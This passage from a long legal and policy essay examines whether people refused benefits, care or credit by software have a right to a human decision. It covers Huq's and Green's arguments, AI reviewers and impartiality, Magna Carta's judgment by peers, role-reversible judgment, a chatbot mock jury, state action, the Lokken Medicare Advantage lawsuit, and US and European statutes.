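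A benefits reviewer mostly lacks facts about the claimant's life, and an explanation of the software can't provide them. Hale can provide them once she knows which facts to dispute. None of these experiments let the affected person respond, so they are good evidence against relying on an official alone to catch errors, but weaker evidence against a hearing. In Idaho, for instance, officials raised most of the budgets they reconsidered.

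### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

According to *The right to human decision*, governments that rule most of the world's population have endorsed some right to have a human decide or review important cases. The best-known argument against such a right is law professor Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision*, which opens with a case that seems to support it. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into it.

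Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, argues that her case is weaker than it seems. He points out that due process guarantees a procedure that keeps errors acceptably low, not a correct decision, and that software often makes fewer errors than people do. He also argues that human decisions are not necessarily more respectful, since a welfare applicant may find it more humiliating to have a stranger assess her failings than a machine. Huq adds that officials often act without giving reasons, and that software designers build reasons into their software in advance.

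Huq takes most seriously the argument that people like Catherine Taylor have information the machine lacks. He replies that a system of human review has to deal with everyone who uses it. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply. Probation officers who overrode a risk tool made its predictions less accurate. Limiting review to people who lose and ask for it does not solve the problem, because those who appeal may be the ones with money and education rather than good cases. Huq calls appellants without good cases "Elizabeth Taylors" and doubts that a reviewer can reliably tell them from the Catherines.

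Suppose software refuses 1,100 people, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer reverses 80 per cent of the wrong refusals that reach her and 10 per cent of the correct ones.

| Who appeals | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 30% of everyone refused | 24 | 30 | 106 |
| 60% of those wrongly refused, 10% of the others | 48 | 10 | 62 |

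Review increases errors if appeals have nothing to do with merit, as Huq fears, and cuts them by more than a third if people with good cases appeal much more often than people with weak ones. The result also depends on the reviewer's skill. If she reversed only 5 per cent of the correct refusals, the second row would end with 91 errors.

The table also gives all errors equal weight. As Huq points out, wrongly paying for an aide costs the state money that could have helped someone else, but wrongly taking an aide away may leave a woman unable to wash. In bail cases, a wrongful release may lead to a violent crime, so Huq's argument is stronger there.

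Huq's evidence on overrides also comes mainly from predictions about how people will behave, where the reviewer and the software answer the same question and the software is often better at it. Hale's dispute is about whether her son lives with her. An official who accepts the son's new lease is correcting a fact, not making a competing prediction. She can then run the software again, which keeps the consistency that Huq values. He would prefer the state to improve its data, but it cannot know that the son has left until somebody tells it. Huq also argues that new reasons are often irrelevant where the law fixes in advance which facts count, but someone must still decide whether those facts are true.

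Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". The software would have to avoid flawed data, meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and comply with due process, privacy and equality. He would not use it where there is nothing measurable to predict or where a decision requires moral judgment. In 2020 he thought machines would be incapable of such judgment for the foreseeable future. Language models can now write a moral recommendation with supporting arguments, so the better reason to leave moral judgments to people is that the public should be able to hold someone responsible for them.

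A well-calibrated system is worth demanding, but neither it nor the testing that Ho and colleagues propose gives Hale a way to show that the system got her case wrong. Huq accepts that people may deserve audits and verification of the system. His argument defeats a general right to have a human redo the machine's work, but not a narrower right to have someone consider evidence the machine never had.

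### How a reviewer can make a bad system acceptable

Green shares Huq's doubts about human review but worries more about its political effects. When critics object that a questionable algorithm makes mistakes or ignores individual circumstances, the agency proposing it replies that a human will make the final decision. If the human can't reliably catch the mistakes, the agency has quieted its critics without answering their objection. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the precision of software that assessed job seekers, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics complained.

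A human reviewer can also take the blame for an automated system's mistakes. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a face recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers for a poor investigation, though the chief himself had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated further, but holds that the chief and the companies were more responsible because they had chosen to put such a system into use.

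Rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions, such as Europe's, are especially easy to satisfy with a nominal reviewer. Green would instead require an agency to publish a written justification for an algorithm before using it, with evidence that any promised human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification. If an algorithm is too unreliable to run without frequent overrides, the agency should improve or abandon it.

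This is a strong argument against relying on the official with four minutes and an "approve" button. An agency that relies on her should have to test her on cases with planted errors and show how many she catches. Green also objects to a right to review after the decision, because by then the harm has happened and many people lack the means to ask. *Goldberg v. Kelly* partly meets that objection by requiring the hearing before welfare payments stop, but this does not help someone who never asks for one. Public approval of the algorithm cannot replace a hearing, because the public would approve Hale's formula without knowing anything about her son.

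### Someone to answer for the outcome

Another reply to Huq is that accuracy does not give anyone the right to rule. Abiri argues that people judge power by whether they can recognise who wrote the rules, understand the reasons and get an impartial review. Without these, he warns, government by algorithm becomes government by no one. Similarly, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* holds that outsiders must be able to understand a decision and identify the official or institution responsible for it.

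A named official should answer for every automated decision, because no one can question software under oath or vote it out. The official need not examine every case, since a minister answers for thousands of decisions she has never seen. But a name alone is not enough. The letters that ended the humanities grants had the acting chairman's name at the bottom, although he had told the DOGE staff that the decision was theirs.

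Officials should therefore be responsible for the parts of a decision they control. The officials who adopted Hale's formula should have to defend its eight-point deduction for living with another adult, and the hearing officer should have to defend her finding about where the son lives. If the agency makes the hearing officer answer for the deduction as well, she is in the same position as the Detroit officers. If nobody has to defend the deduction, Hale has no one to persuade that it is wrong.

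### Software as the reviewer

An agency could also have AI check decisions that people have made. Martin and colleagues list checking draft decisions for errors as a possible use of AI in unemployment insurance. The existing system needs help, since states paid 97 per cent of unemployment claims on time before the Covid-19 pandemic but fewer than 60 per cent when applications surged. Software could read every refusal within minutes, including those of people who would never appeal, which would reduce Huq's problem of who asks for review. It could also apply one standard to every refusal, whereas two hearing officers may disagree about the same file, but an agency would first have to check that a language model is consistent.

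But checking every refusal can also introduce errors. In the example above, a reviewer that examined all 1,100 refusals and reversed 80 per cent of the wrong ones would create more errors than it fixed if it also reversed more than 8 per cent of the right ones. An agency can measure that rate on old cases before it starts. It can also have the software send doubtful refusals to a person instead of reversing them.

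How well one AI system can review another depends largely on whether they make the same mistakes. If the first system is wrong 200 times and a different one catches 80 per cent of the errors, 40 remain. A copy of the first system might catch almost none, and its agreement would look like confirmation. The reviewing system should also receive the file before it receives the original decision, as the official who decides afresh does, so that the decision does not influence its assessment.

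Due process also requires an impartial decision-maker. In 1927 the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the Ohio mayor who tried the case received a fee only when he convicted. In 1972 it ruled against another Ohio mayor, who kept none of the fines but ran a village that depended on them. Software has no personal income at stake, but its decisions can still be biased toward the agency's finances if an agency short of money writes the instructions or pays the vendor a share of the savings. An agency that wants its AI reviewer to be impartial should therefore let a body outside its budget choose and instruct the software, and should publish the instructions.

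Bias might be easier to prove in software than in a person, because a lawyer can re-run old cases with only the claimant's race changed. The law presumes that human officials are honest, and the Supreme Court relied on that presumption in 1975 when it let a medical board both investigate a doctor and judge his case. There is no good reason to extend the presumption to software that anyone can test.

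*Goldberg* adds that an official who took part in a decision should not review it. A copy of the model that refused Hale has no memory of the refusal and no pride to defend, but it has the same tendencies that led to it, so using the copy as the reviewer would defeat the purpose of the rule. A separately built model under independent control would have a much better claim to be impartial. The cases on impartiality all concerned human deciders. Whether the decider must also be Hale's equal is a separate question.

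A hearing requires more than impartiality. *Goldberg* entitled welfare recipients to appear in person and question witnesses, and Huq concedes that a hearing is hard to imagine without a human who listens or reads. An agency could stay within existing law by letting software reverse a refusal or refer it to a hearing officer, but never uphold it when the person asks for a hearing. Hale could then get her aide back in minutes if the software accepted the lease. If it did not, she could still show the lease to an official, who would have to give reasons for rejecting it.

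## Judgment by peers and the machine judge

An independent, well-tested AI reviewer might be more impartial than the officials who now decide Ruth Hale's case, but it would not be her peer. Chapter 39 of Magna Carta let the king act against a free man by "the lawful judgment of his peers" or by the law of the land. Some lawyers see the idea of judgment by peers as a reason to refuse a machine judge, even one that decides well and explains its decisions.

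### Equals before juries

In 1215 a man's peers were people of his own rank, usually men who held land from the same lord. The lord or his steward presided over a feudal court, but the tenants who had to attend it gave the judgment. The barons held their land from King John, so they wanted other barons to judge them, not royal justices whom he could appoint and dismiss. Under Chapter 21, likewise, earls and barons could be fined only by their peers.

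Peers mainly decided how the accused would have to prove his innocence, for example by ordeal or combat, and what would happen if he failed. They seldom weighed evidence as jurors do now. Juries already existed, but they were groups of neighbours whom royal officials required to report under oath what they knew, such as who held a field or whom the district suspected of theft.

In November 1215, five months after King John granted Magna Carta, a church council forbade priests to bless ordeals. English judges soon had to find another way to decide guilt, and began asking a panel of neighbours. Lawyers gradually came to call this judgment by peers. In a case of about 1302, a knight objected that only his peers should judge him, and the court gave him a jury of knights. In 1769 Blackstone wrote that the charter secured trial by jury to every Englishman. Noblemen kept something closer to the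 old arrangement, since the House of Lords tried its own members for serious crimes until 1948.

American law dropped the requirement of equal rank and defines a peer as a member of the community with equal legal standing. In *Strauder v. West Virginia* (1880), the Supreme Court overturned a Black man's murder conviction because state law allowed only white men on juries. The Court described jurors as the defendant's neighbours and fellows, "persons having the same legal status in society as that which he holds". A defendant today can't insist on jurors who share his job, income or race, though officials may not exclude people because of their race. A professional judge is also a peer in this sense.

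### The word "or"

The charter joins the judgment of peers and the law of the land with the Latin word *vel*, which ordinarily means "or". In a letter to the barons a month earlier, John had offered the same alternatives in the opposite order, the law of the kingdom or the judgment of their peers in his court. But medieval scribes sometimes wrote *vel* where they meant "and", and some historians have suggested that the barons wanted both protections.

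If Magna Carta required both judgment by peers and the law of the land, a free man could not lose his land or liberty unless his equals had judged him, and every later decision by a judge or official sitting alone would breach the charter. English law never went that far. American drafters also treated the two as separable. North Carolina's constitution of 1776 kept "the law of the land" and left out the peers, while the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, which governed the territory beyond the Ohio River, kept both and joined them with "or". The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process without mentioning peers, because the framers guaranteed juries elsewhere.

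A decision can therefore be lawful even if no peer made it, and Hale could not win a challenge to her state's software merely by pointing out that it isn't her equal. But "or" does not let the government choose whichever route is convenient. The Constitution separately requires a jury for serious crimes and, under the Seventh Amendment, for "suits at common law" in federal court, meaning the kinds of claim that English common-law courts traditionally heard.

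### When a jury is compulsory

George Jarkesy launched two investment funds between 2007 and 2010 and raised about $24 million from 120 investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of lying about who audited the funds and of inflating their value to collect higher fees. A 2010 statute let the commission either sue him in court or try the case itself. It chose to try the case before an official on its own staff, and ordered Jarkesy and his firm to pay a $300,000 penalty.

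In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Jarkesy had a right to a jury, because the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to penalize him for conduct much like common-law fraud. Chief Justice John Roberts asked whether the claim was "legal in nature", which depends partly on whether it resembles an old common-law claim and more on the remedy the government wants. Judges without juries could always order a defendant to give back money, since that restores the earlier position, but only the common-law courts could impose a penalty meant to punish or deter.

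Roberts then considered an exception for "public rights", matters that Congress may leave to an agency without a jury. The exception began with *Murray's Lessee*, the case about Samuel Swartwout's land, and the Court has since applied it to areas including immigration, customs, public lands and the granting of public benefits. Roberts admitted that the Court had never fully explained which matters count as public rights. But he refused to extend the exception to fraud claims for the sake of efficiency, since the government could nearly always find some small advantage in avoiding a jury.

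Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, replied that Congress had relied on the Court's earlier rulings when it passed more than 200 statutes letting agencies impose such penalties. *Jarkesy* has little effect on Hale, because public benefits are on the list of public rights and the Court has never applied the Seventh Amendment to the states.

A federal agency that used software to find people guilty of fraud and fine them would need a jury, however clear the software's explanations were, just as the commission needed one even though its official had written a lengthy decision. Michigan's unemployment software also accused people of fraud, but a state ran it, not a federal agency.

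Nobody has asked the Supreme Court whether software could sit on a jury. The Seventh Amendment says that the right "shall be preserved", which points to the jury as people knew it in 1791. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring, quoted a writer of that period who valued jurors "drawn from the body of the people" because they could check the judges. A commercial model would be very hard to fit into that description.

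### What peers bring to a judgment

The barons cared most about equal standing. A judge has it as a citizen, though her office sets her apart while she sits. Software has no legal status. A legislature could give it one, as legislatures do for companies, but nobody thinks a company could serve on a jury, so legal status alone would not be enough. A juror's standing is meaningful because she has a life of her own under the same government.

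That life also exposes her to the law she applies. A juror who convicts someone of theft could be charged with theft herself, and so could a judge. An AI system cannot go to prison or lose its home care, and improving current models would not change that. This is the clearest difference between an AI judge and a human judge or juror, though some future machine may have interests that punishment could harm.

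Knowledge of ordinary life is different, because machines can have more or less of it. Language models train on a great deal of writing about night shifts, ageing parents and unreliable buses, and may describe them better than a judge who has experienced none of them. But the models haven't lived through any of it, and what people write is an uneven record of how they live. An agency could test whether a model understands a claimant's circumstances well enough, and could fairly test judges too.

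Mercy means sparing someone who has no right to be spared. Law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez argued in a February 2026 lecture that legal rules cannot fully explain mercy, so it will be much harder to automate than justice (UConn School of Law, *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Jurors can show mercy by acquitting a defendant whom the evidence proves guilty, a power called jury nullification. Judges have less power to show mercy, and they use it mostly when they choose a sentence.

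A designer could make software lenient, but if it followed a rule, such as halving the sentence of anyone who cares for a young child, the defendant would be entitled to the reduction and it would not be mercy. Reductions granted at random would be a lottery. A language model fits neither case, because it can write a moving argument for leniency that no rule dictated. Whether that counts as mercy depends on whether mercy requires a person who could have been harsh and was tempted to be. The practical worry is easier to settle. A jury that refuses to convict affects one case, but if a widely used model never convicted anyone of some offence, a company's engineers would in effect have repealed the statute.

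Benefit decisions leave little room for mercy, since most officials have no power to pay someone who fails the eligibility test. Due process restrains what government takes, so unexplained mercy raises no due process problem for the person who receives it. It can still be unfair to others if it goes mostly to people of one race.

Jurors answer to the community because they come from it and go home to it after the trial. Nobody can vote them out, and English judges have not been able to punish them for their verdicts since 1670. Many American state judges face elections, while federal judges serve for life unless Congress removes them. An AI judge could be held accountable only through the officials who chose it. A court also draws a new jury for each trial, and the lawyers can object to particular jurors, so one juror's prejudice does limited damage. If a court used the same model in every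 case, any bias in the model could affect all of them, as if one person sat on every jury.

### Role-reversible judgment

The most developed argument against machine judges is based on one of these qualities, exposure to the same law. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expected machines to outperform human experts more and more often, so they looked for a defence of human judgment that would hold even then.

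1. In a democracy, citizens are collectively responsible for judging one another, and the person who judges could have been any of them.
2. Whoever judges should therefore be vulnerable in turn to the process and effects of such judgments.
3. This is valuable in itself, even if it makes decisions no more accurate.
4. An AI system is not vulnerable in this way.
5. So people should keep certain kinds of judgment for themselves, even when machines do better.

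Their main example is the criminal jury. They concede that role-reversibility was not the historical reason for juries, but think it explains some of the jury's central features and is among the best reasons to keep it. They add that the legal system will not be ready for robot jurors until it has robot defendants.

The claim that judges must be vulnerable could mean that they must be legally subject to the same treatment as the people they judge. Nearly every judge meets that standard in a theft trial, but some accepted judges do not. An immigration judge who is an American citizen, for example, can never be deported. The claim could also mean that judges must run a real risk of the same fate. Few would qualify, since a well-paid judge is very unlikely to lose a home aide for lack of money. The argument works best on the legal meaning, although immigration courts are an uncomfortable exception,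 which its defenders could call a defect of those courts.

Defenders of AI judges might reply that citizens can rule themselves through a machine. According to passages that the law professor Frank Pasquale quotes in a 2019 review for Jotwell, a judge should be able to tell the losing party that the decision reflects "constraints that we have decided to impose on ourselves". Voters who adopted an AI judge, and would have to appear before it themselves, could say that too. But the losing party should also be able to say that the process is "one that we exercise ourselves", and nobody could say that of a machine judge. The argument therefore allows a legislature to write the rules into software, but not to let software make the remaining choice about how they apply to someone.

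Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that reversibility is valuable only as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges may achieve those ends without it. For example, being subject to the law discourages a human judge from carelessness or cruelty, but software has no interests of its own to protect, so it may not need the same discipline. This is a good objection as far as the judge's conduct goes. However, the people who own or instruct the software do have interests, and subjecting them to its decisions would serve much the same purpose.

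Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have since strengthened their case by connecting it with mercy. A person who could be in the defendant's place can feel that it might have been her, which helps her to spare him. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, conclude that mercy is central to a humane legal system and that no one could automate it, even in principle. If they are right, reversibility serves a purpose that a machine cannot, which answers Ebrahimi Afrouzi for criminal trials. The argument applies much less to decisions in which nobody has the power to be merciful.

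Pasquale extends the argument to those decisions. He thinks people who may lose benefits should plead their case to someone who can feel what that loss would mean, and he criticises the balancing in *Mathews* for often ignoring claimants' dignity. He also relies on an old Supreme Court case, *Morgan v. United States*, for the rule that whoever hears a case must decide it, so officials may not simply collect evidence for a machine to judge. That rule supports Hale's hearing officer more firmly than role-reversibility does, because courts already enforce it to some extent. No court has held that due process requires a judge who could change places with the person judged.

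### How fair people think machine judges are

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) bears on whether ordinary people share this objection. Americans read short stories in which a man named John Smith was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, denied bail on a marijuana charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether the decider was an experienced human or an algorithm described as highly accurate, whether John had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was an easily followed flowchart or too complex to describe.

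Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The researchers then repeated the experiment on more people with the bail story alone.

| Change to the story | Effect on rating, first study (1,710 people) | Effect on rating, bail study (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides, not a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The reasoning is easy to follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

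Hearings and clear reasoning raised the ratings of human and machine judges by about the same amount. In the bail study, the two together added 0.582 points, almost exactly what using an algorithm took away. People therefore rated an AI judge that listened and could be understood about as fair as a human judge who did neither, and a human judge who did both as fairer still. The researchers had expected people to object less to a machine deciding about a camera than about a prison sentence, but the gap between human and machine judges did not differ reliably between the stories.

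Participants preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether John had a voice, or whether the judge understood him, mattered less. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the analysis depends on an assumption the data cannot test. If the assumption holds, much of the preference could fade as people see accurate machines. But nobody asked the participants whether a judge should live under the same law as John, so the experiment can't show that they don't care about it. The experiment also tested whether someone could trace how the result arose, but not a statement of reasons of the kind a benefits agency owes.

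*Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment on redistributing money in which more than 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker. Fear of human bias was not the cause. Participants nevertheless rated human decisions more favourably, and their own financial interests and ideas of fairness influenced the ratings most. Such findings are useful to a government worried about public trust, but a popular procedure can still deny someone a fair chance to answer.

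### Three chatbots on a jury

In October 2025 the University of North Carolina's law school used three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, as the jury in a mock trial. Law students played the lawyers and witnesses, and software transcribed their words for the models during the trial. Henry Justus, a Black 17-year-old, was accused of helping to rob a white pupil. Another boy had demanded the money. The prosecution said that Justus, who was much bigger than the victim, had boxed him in and smiled. Justus said he had not moved and had known nothing about a robbery.

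The models then deliberated over several rounds. ChatGPT leaned towards conviction at first because the victim had identified Justus immediately and consistently, Claude argued for acquittal, and Grok said it was torn. They finally voted unanimously to acquit because the evidence of a shared intention to rob was too ambiguous. Joseph Kennedy, the professor who designed the trial and presided as judge, based it on a juvenile case in which he had defended the accused. The judge in that case convicted quickly and an appeals court upheld the conviction, according to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025).

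One acquittal in one simulated trial doesn't show that the models were fairer than the judge, or that they missed something he saw. The models read a transcript of a performance by students, while the judge watched the real witnesses. Re-running the transcript many times with only the defendant's race changed would be a much better test for bias than a single verdict.

The panel that discussed the trial afterwards raised two of the qualities that peers supply. Eisha Jain, a law professor, said that real jurors draw on their own lives, such as how they judged things at 15, and the models' deliberation contained none of this. She also doubted that a model would think of nullification or ask why the case was in a criminal court at all. Her doubt applies only to current models, since someone could tell a model that it has the power to nullify. Whether the public would want a chatbot to use that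 power is a harder question. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel, noticed that models had reported confidence of about 0.55 while calling themselves undecided. If the number meant a 55 per cent chance of guilt, a juror applying the criminal standard should vote to acquit.

Kennedy himself thinks AI should not serve on criminal juries, because people need other humans to judge them when their liberty is at stake. He also pointed out that most defendants accept a plea bargain and never face a jury, and asked how an AI trial compares with no trial. This is a fair challenge to anyone who defends the jury without considering how few defendants get one, though a government could also respond by holding more trials with human juries.

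Courts have so far mostly used AI to help judges. Germany has a system that sorts thousands of similar cases, and judges in Rotterdam have tried a language model that helps them write criminal judgments, as Metikoš and van Domselaar report. Private arbitration has moved faster. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only on paper. A human arbitrator reviews and signs the award. Unlike Hale, the companies in these disputes agree to use the system.

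### Whether reasons can replace standing

Juries need not give reasons, perhaps because their authority comes from who the jurors are. On this view, a defendant must accept the verdict because his equals reached it, and he might have been a juror in another trial. A machine lacks that standing, so the only grounds for accepting its decision are the reasons given for it, and those would have to be complete.

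Juries may convict without giving reasons partly because they are the defendant's equals, but also because the trial is open. Few people would accept a prison sentence from twelve equals who had only read a secret file. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), about a man convicted of murdering a politician. European law gives litigants a right to a reasoned judgment, but the court accepted that lay jurors need not write one, provided the accused can understand why they convicted him. Taxquet won because the judge had put only vague questions to the jury, which left him unable to understand its verdict.

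An agency therefore cannot justify unexplained software decisions by pointing out that juries give no reasons. The model is not Hale's peer, and nothing like a public trial comes before its output. But a machine's authority need not depend entirely on its reasons. People accept a blood test without any explanation from the equipment because someone can repeat the test and show how often it errs. An official can also adopt a machine's conclusion and defend it as her own, and her office then supplies some of the authority that the machine lacks.

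A further difficulty arises if the printed reasons have no connection with the decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even an AI system that accurately predicted a good judge's decision would do so through correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. He holds that a judgment, unlike a prediction, needs to rest on its rationale. On that account, a machine judge would lack reasons as well as standing.

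He may be right about how the models work, but an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. Mathematicians accept a proof from a computer once they or a proof checker has verified every step. Hale can likewise check the grounds in a letter.

Much of a judge's work involves questions that reasons can narrow but not settle. Two careful people can read the same record and disagree about whether a witness told the truth, or whether a man deserves five years or ten, and each can write a respectable opinion. The loser then has to accept the decision partly because of who made it. A juror or a judge can ask for that acceptance as someone who lives under the same law. Software can't, so a court that lets it make the final choice asks the loser to defer to a system that isn't subject to the law as he is and doesn't answer to him.

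Very little in Hale's case falls into this category. A lease can settle whether her son has moved out. It is harder to tell whether a witness is lying about the lease, and a person should decide that. The eight-point deduction is a choice about what the state owes its old people. Hale has no right to a jury on that choice, but officials and legislators who will grow old in the same state should make it.

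## Private decisions and the statutes that grant similar rights

The constitutional argument for Ruth Hale works only because a state agency ended her home care. If a private insurer had used the same software to refuse her the same aide, the due process clause would not protect her. The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee opens with the words "nor shall any State", and since 1883 the Supreme Court has held that it restrains governments, not private people or companies. Lawyers call this the state action rule.

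### State action

In 1971 a private electricity company in York, Pennsylvania, cut off Catherine Jackson's supply over unpaid bills. Jackson argued that it owed her notice and a hearing first. The company was heavily regulated, with a state licence and something close to a monopoly, and a state commission had on file the terms that let it disconnect people. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that none of this made the disconnection the state's act. Jackson needed to show a close link between the state and the disconnection itself, such as an order from officials.

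Due process does not bind a bank that refuses a loan, however closely regulators watch it, and it usually does not bind an insurer. *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999) concerned a Pennsylvania law that let insurers stop paying for an injured worker's treatment while a reviewer considered whether it was necessary. The Supreme Court held that the insurers were making private decisions, even though the state had designed the procedure. In 2020, a federal appeals court similarly held that YouTube had not become a government actor by opening its site to the public.

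The usual defence of the rule is that a disappointed customer can go elsewhere. That did little for Jackson, and it does little for a borrower if every bank in town buys its scores from the same agency. But without the rule, a newspaper might owe a hearing to every writer it turned down.

### When a vendor acts for the state

A government can't avoid its constitutional duties by hiring a company to carry them out. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), a North Carolina prisoner who had torn his Achilles tendon claimed that a private doctor, working part-time at the prison under contract, had treated him poorly. The Supreme Court held that the doctor acted for the state because the state owed West medical care and had chosen to provide it through him. A company that scores benefit claims for a welfare department is in much the same position.

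A claimant must prove that a vendor is a state actor only when she wants damages or an order against the vendor itself. In most lawsuits about benefits the question never comes up, because the claimant sues the agency that adopted the score. Houston's teachers similarly sued their school district and not the vendor, SAS.

Government funding alone doesn't make a private company's decisions state action. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), private nursing homes in New York decided that some Medicaid patients needed less care and should move. The state paid the medical bills of more than 90 per cent of the homes' patients and adjusted their benefits after such decisions. The Supreme Court still found no state action, because the homes' doctors had applied their own professional standards. By contrast, a federal appeals court found state action in *Barrows v. Becerra* (2022), where private hospitals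 had applied a federal rule about the expected length of a stay when they reclassified Medicare patients from inpatients to outpatients.

For software, the most useful question is whose criteria the company is applying. A vendor that applies an agency's rules to the agency's claimants is probably acting for the government.

### One refusal in two kinds of Medicare

Medicare, the federal health programme for Americans over 65 and some disabled people, comes in two forms, so either the government or a private insurer can make nearly the same decision. In Original Medicare the government pays doctors and hospitals itself. In Medicare Advantage it pays a private insurer a fixed monthly sum for each member, and the insurer decides what to cover.

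Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in 2022. His Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealth, paid for a short stay in a nursing home and then stopped, and his family paid for his care until he died the next year. His estate and other patients' families sued in 2023. They allege that the company relied on nH Predict, a tool that uses earlier patients' records to estimate how long a patient will need nursing-home care, and overrode doctors who disagreed. They also allege that patients who appeal win more than nine times out of ten. That figure has the same weakness as Idaho's 62 per cent, since people with strong cases are the most likely to appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

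The families' surviving claims rest on contract. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) reports that the plan documents promised coverage decisions made by clinicians, and that the issue in the lawsuit is whether the insurer kept that promise. Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal Medicare law displaced several of the state-law claims, but he let those based on the plan's own terms go ahead (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). The families may win a human decision because the insurer promised one, and an insurer that made no such promise would be much harder to sue on this ground.

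The case is still in its early stages after three years. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the insurer to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. In September the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the families until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) shows. The company wanted to add the "filed-rate" defence, roughly that a court may not award damages that would in effect change a price a regulator has accepted. The families had objected that this came more than a year after the deadline, in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). When the court allowed the amendment, it had not yet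 decided whether the families could sue on behalf of all the affected patients or whether the tool had overridden anyone's doctor.

The families might instead have raised due process. In *Grijalva v. Shalala* (1998), the Ninth Circuit held that private plans acted for the government when they refused care to Medicare patients, and it approved an order requiring clear written reasons. The Supreme Court set the ruling aside the following year and told the lower court to reconsider the case in light of *Sullivan*. The Court has not settled the question since, but *Sullivan* gives the insurers the stronger argument.

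Original Medicare seldom required advance approval for treatment until January 2026, when the government began a six-state trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The trial covers treatments that officials think doctors overuse, such as keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Technology companies use AI to screen the requests, and a licensed clinician must approve any refusal. Each company earns a share of Medicare's savings.

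Here state action is easy to show, because the companies apply Medicare's coverage rules to Medicare's patients and spend Medicare's money. Their payment terms are troubling because they earn more when Medicare pays less. *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982) concerned private insurers that ran hearings on Medicare claims for the government. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement partly because federal funds covered both the claims and the hearing officers' salaries, so the officers had no financial stake in the outcome. The companies here can't rely on that reasoning. The government's best reply is that they only screen requests, and that an official with no share in the savings hears any later appeal.

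A refusal in advance isn't a formal decision on a claim, so the doctor may resubmit the request, but the patient can bring that appeal only if she has the treatment, risking the bill, and Medicare then refuses to pay. Her due process claim may also fail because the Court held in *Sullivan* that a worker had no protected interest in payment for treatment until someone had established that it was necessary, and the government would argue the same about a knee operation.

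Members of private plans are in some ways better off. Federal regulations require Medicare Advantage insurers to give specific reasons for a refusal, have a health professional review it and consider the patient's own circumstances. Members can also appeal before treatment. These protections come from legislation and regulation, which are the only sources of protection for most private decisions.

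### Credit refusals in the United States

Suppose Hale asks a bank for a loan to pay for an aide herself. She fails both tests for due process because she has no entitlement to the loan and the bank isn't the state. But in 1976 Congress added a duty to explain to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If the bank refuses the loan, it must tell her within 30 days of receiving her completed application, and it must either give her its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

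Federal regulations set a fairly demanding standard for "specific" reasons. The bank must name the principal reasons it actually relied on. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the bank's internal standards isn't enough. The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can cite "length of residence", for example, without saying whether she has lived at her address for too short a time. If the lender relied on a credit report, a companion statute lets her get the report free and dispute errors in it.

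In 2022 the consumer finance regulator advised that a lender can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for failing to give reasons. The regulator has since withdrawn much of its guidance, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulations, and applicants can sue to enforce it. For lenders, Congress has therefore enacted something close to step 5 of the constitutional argument, because a bank may not rely on a model to refuse people if it can't identify its principal reasons. Many lenders produce these reasons with post-hoc methods like SHAP, and these rules don't require a human to look at the application at any stage.

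### Europe and Britain

The GDPR binds both companies and public bodies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

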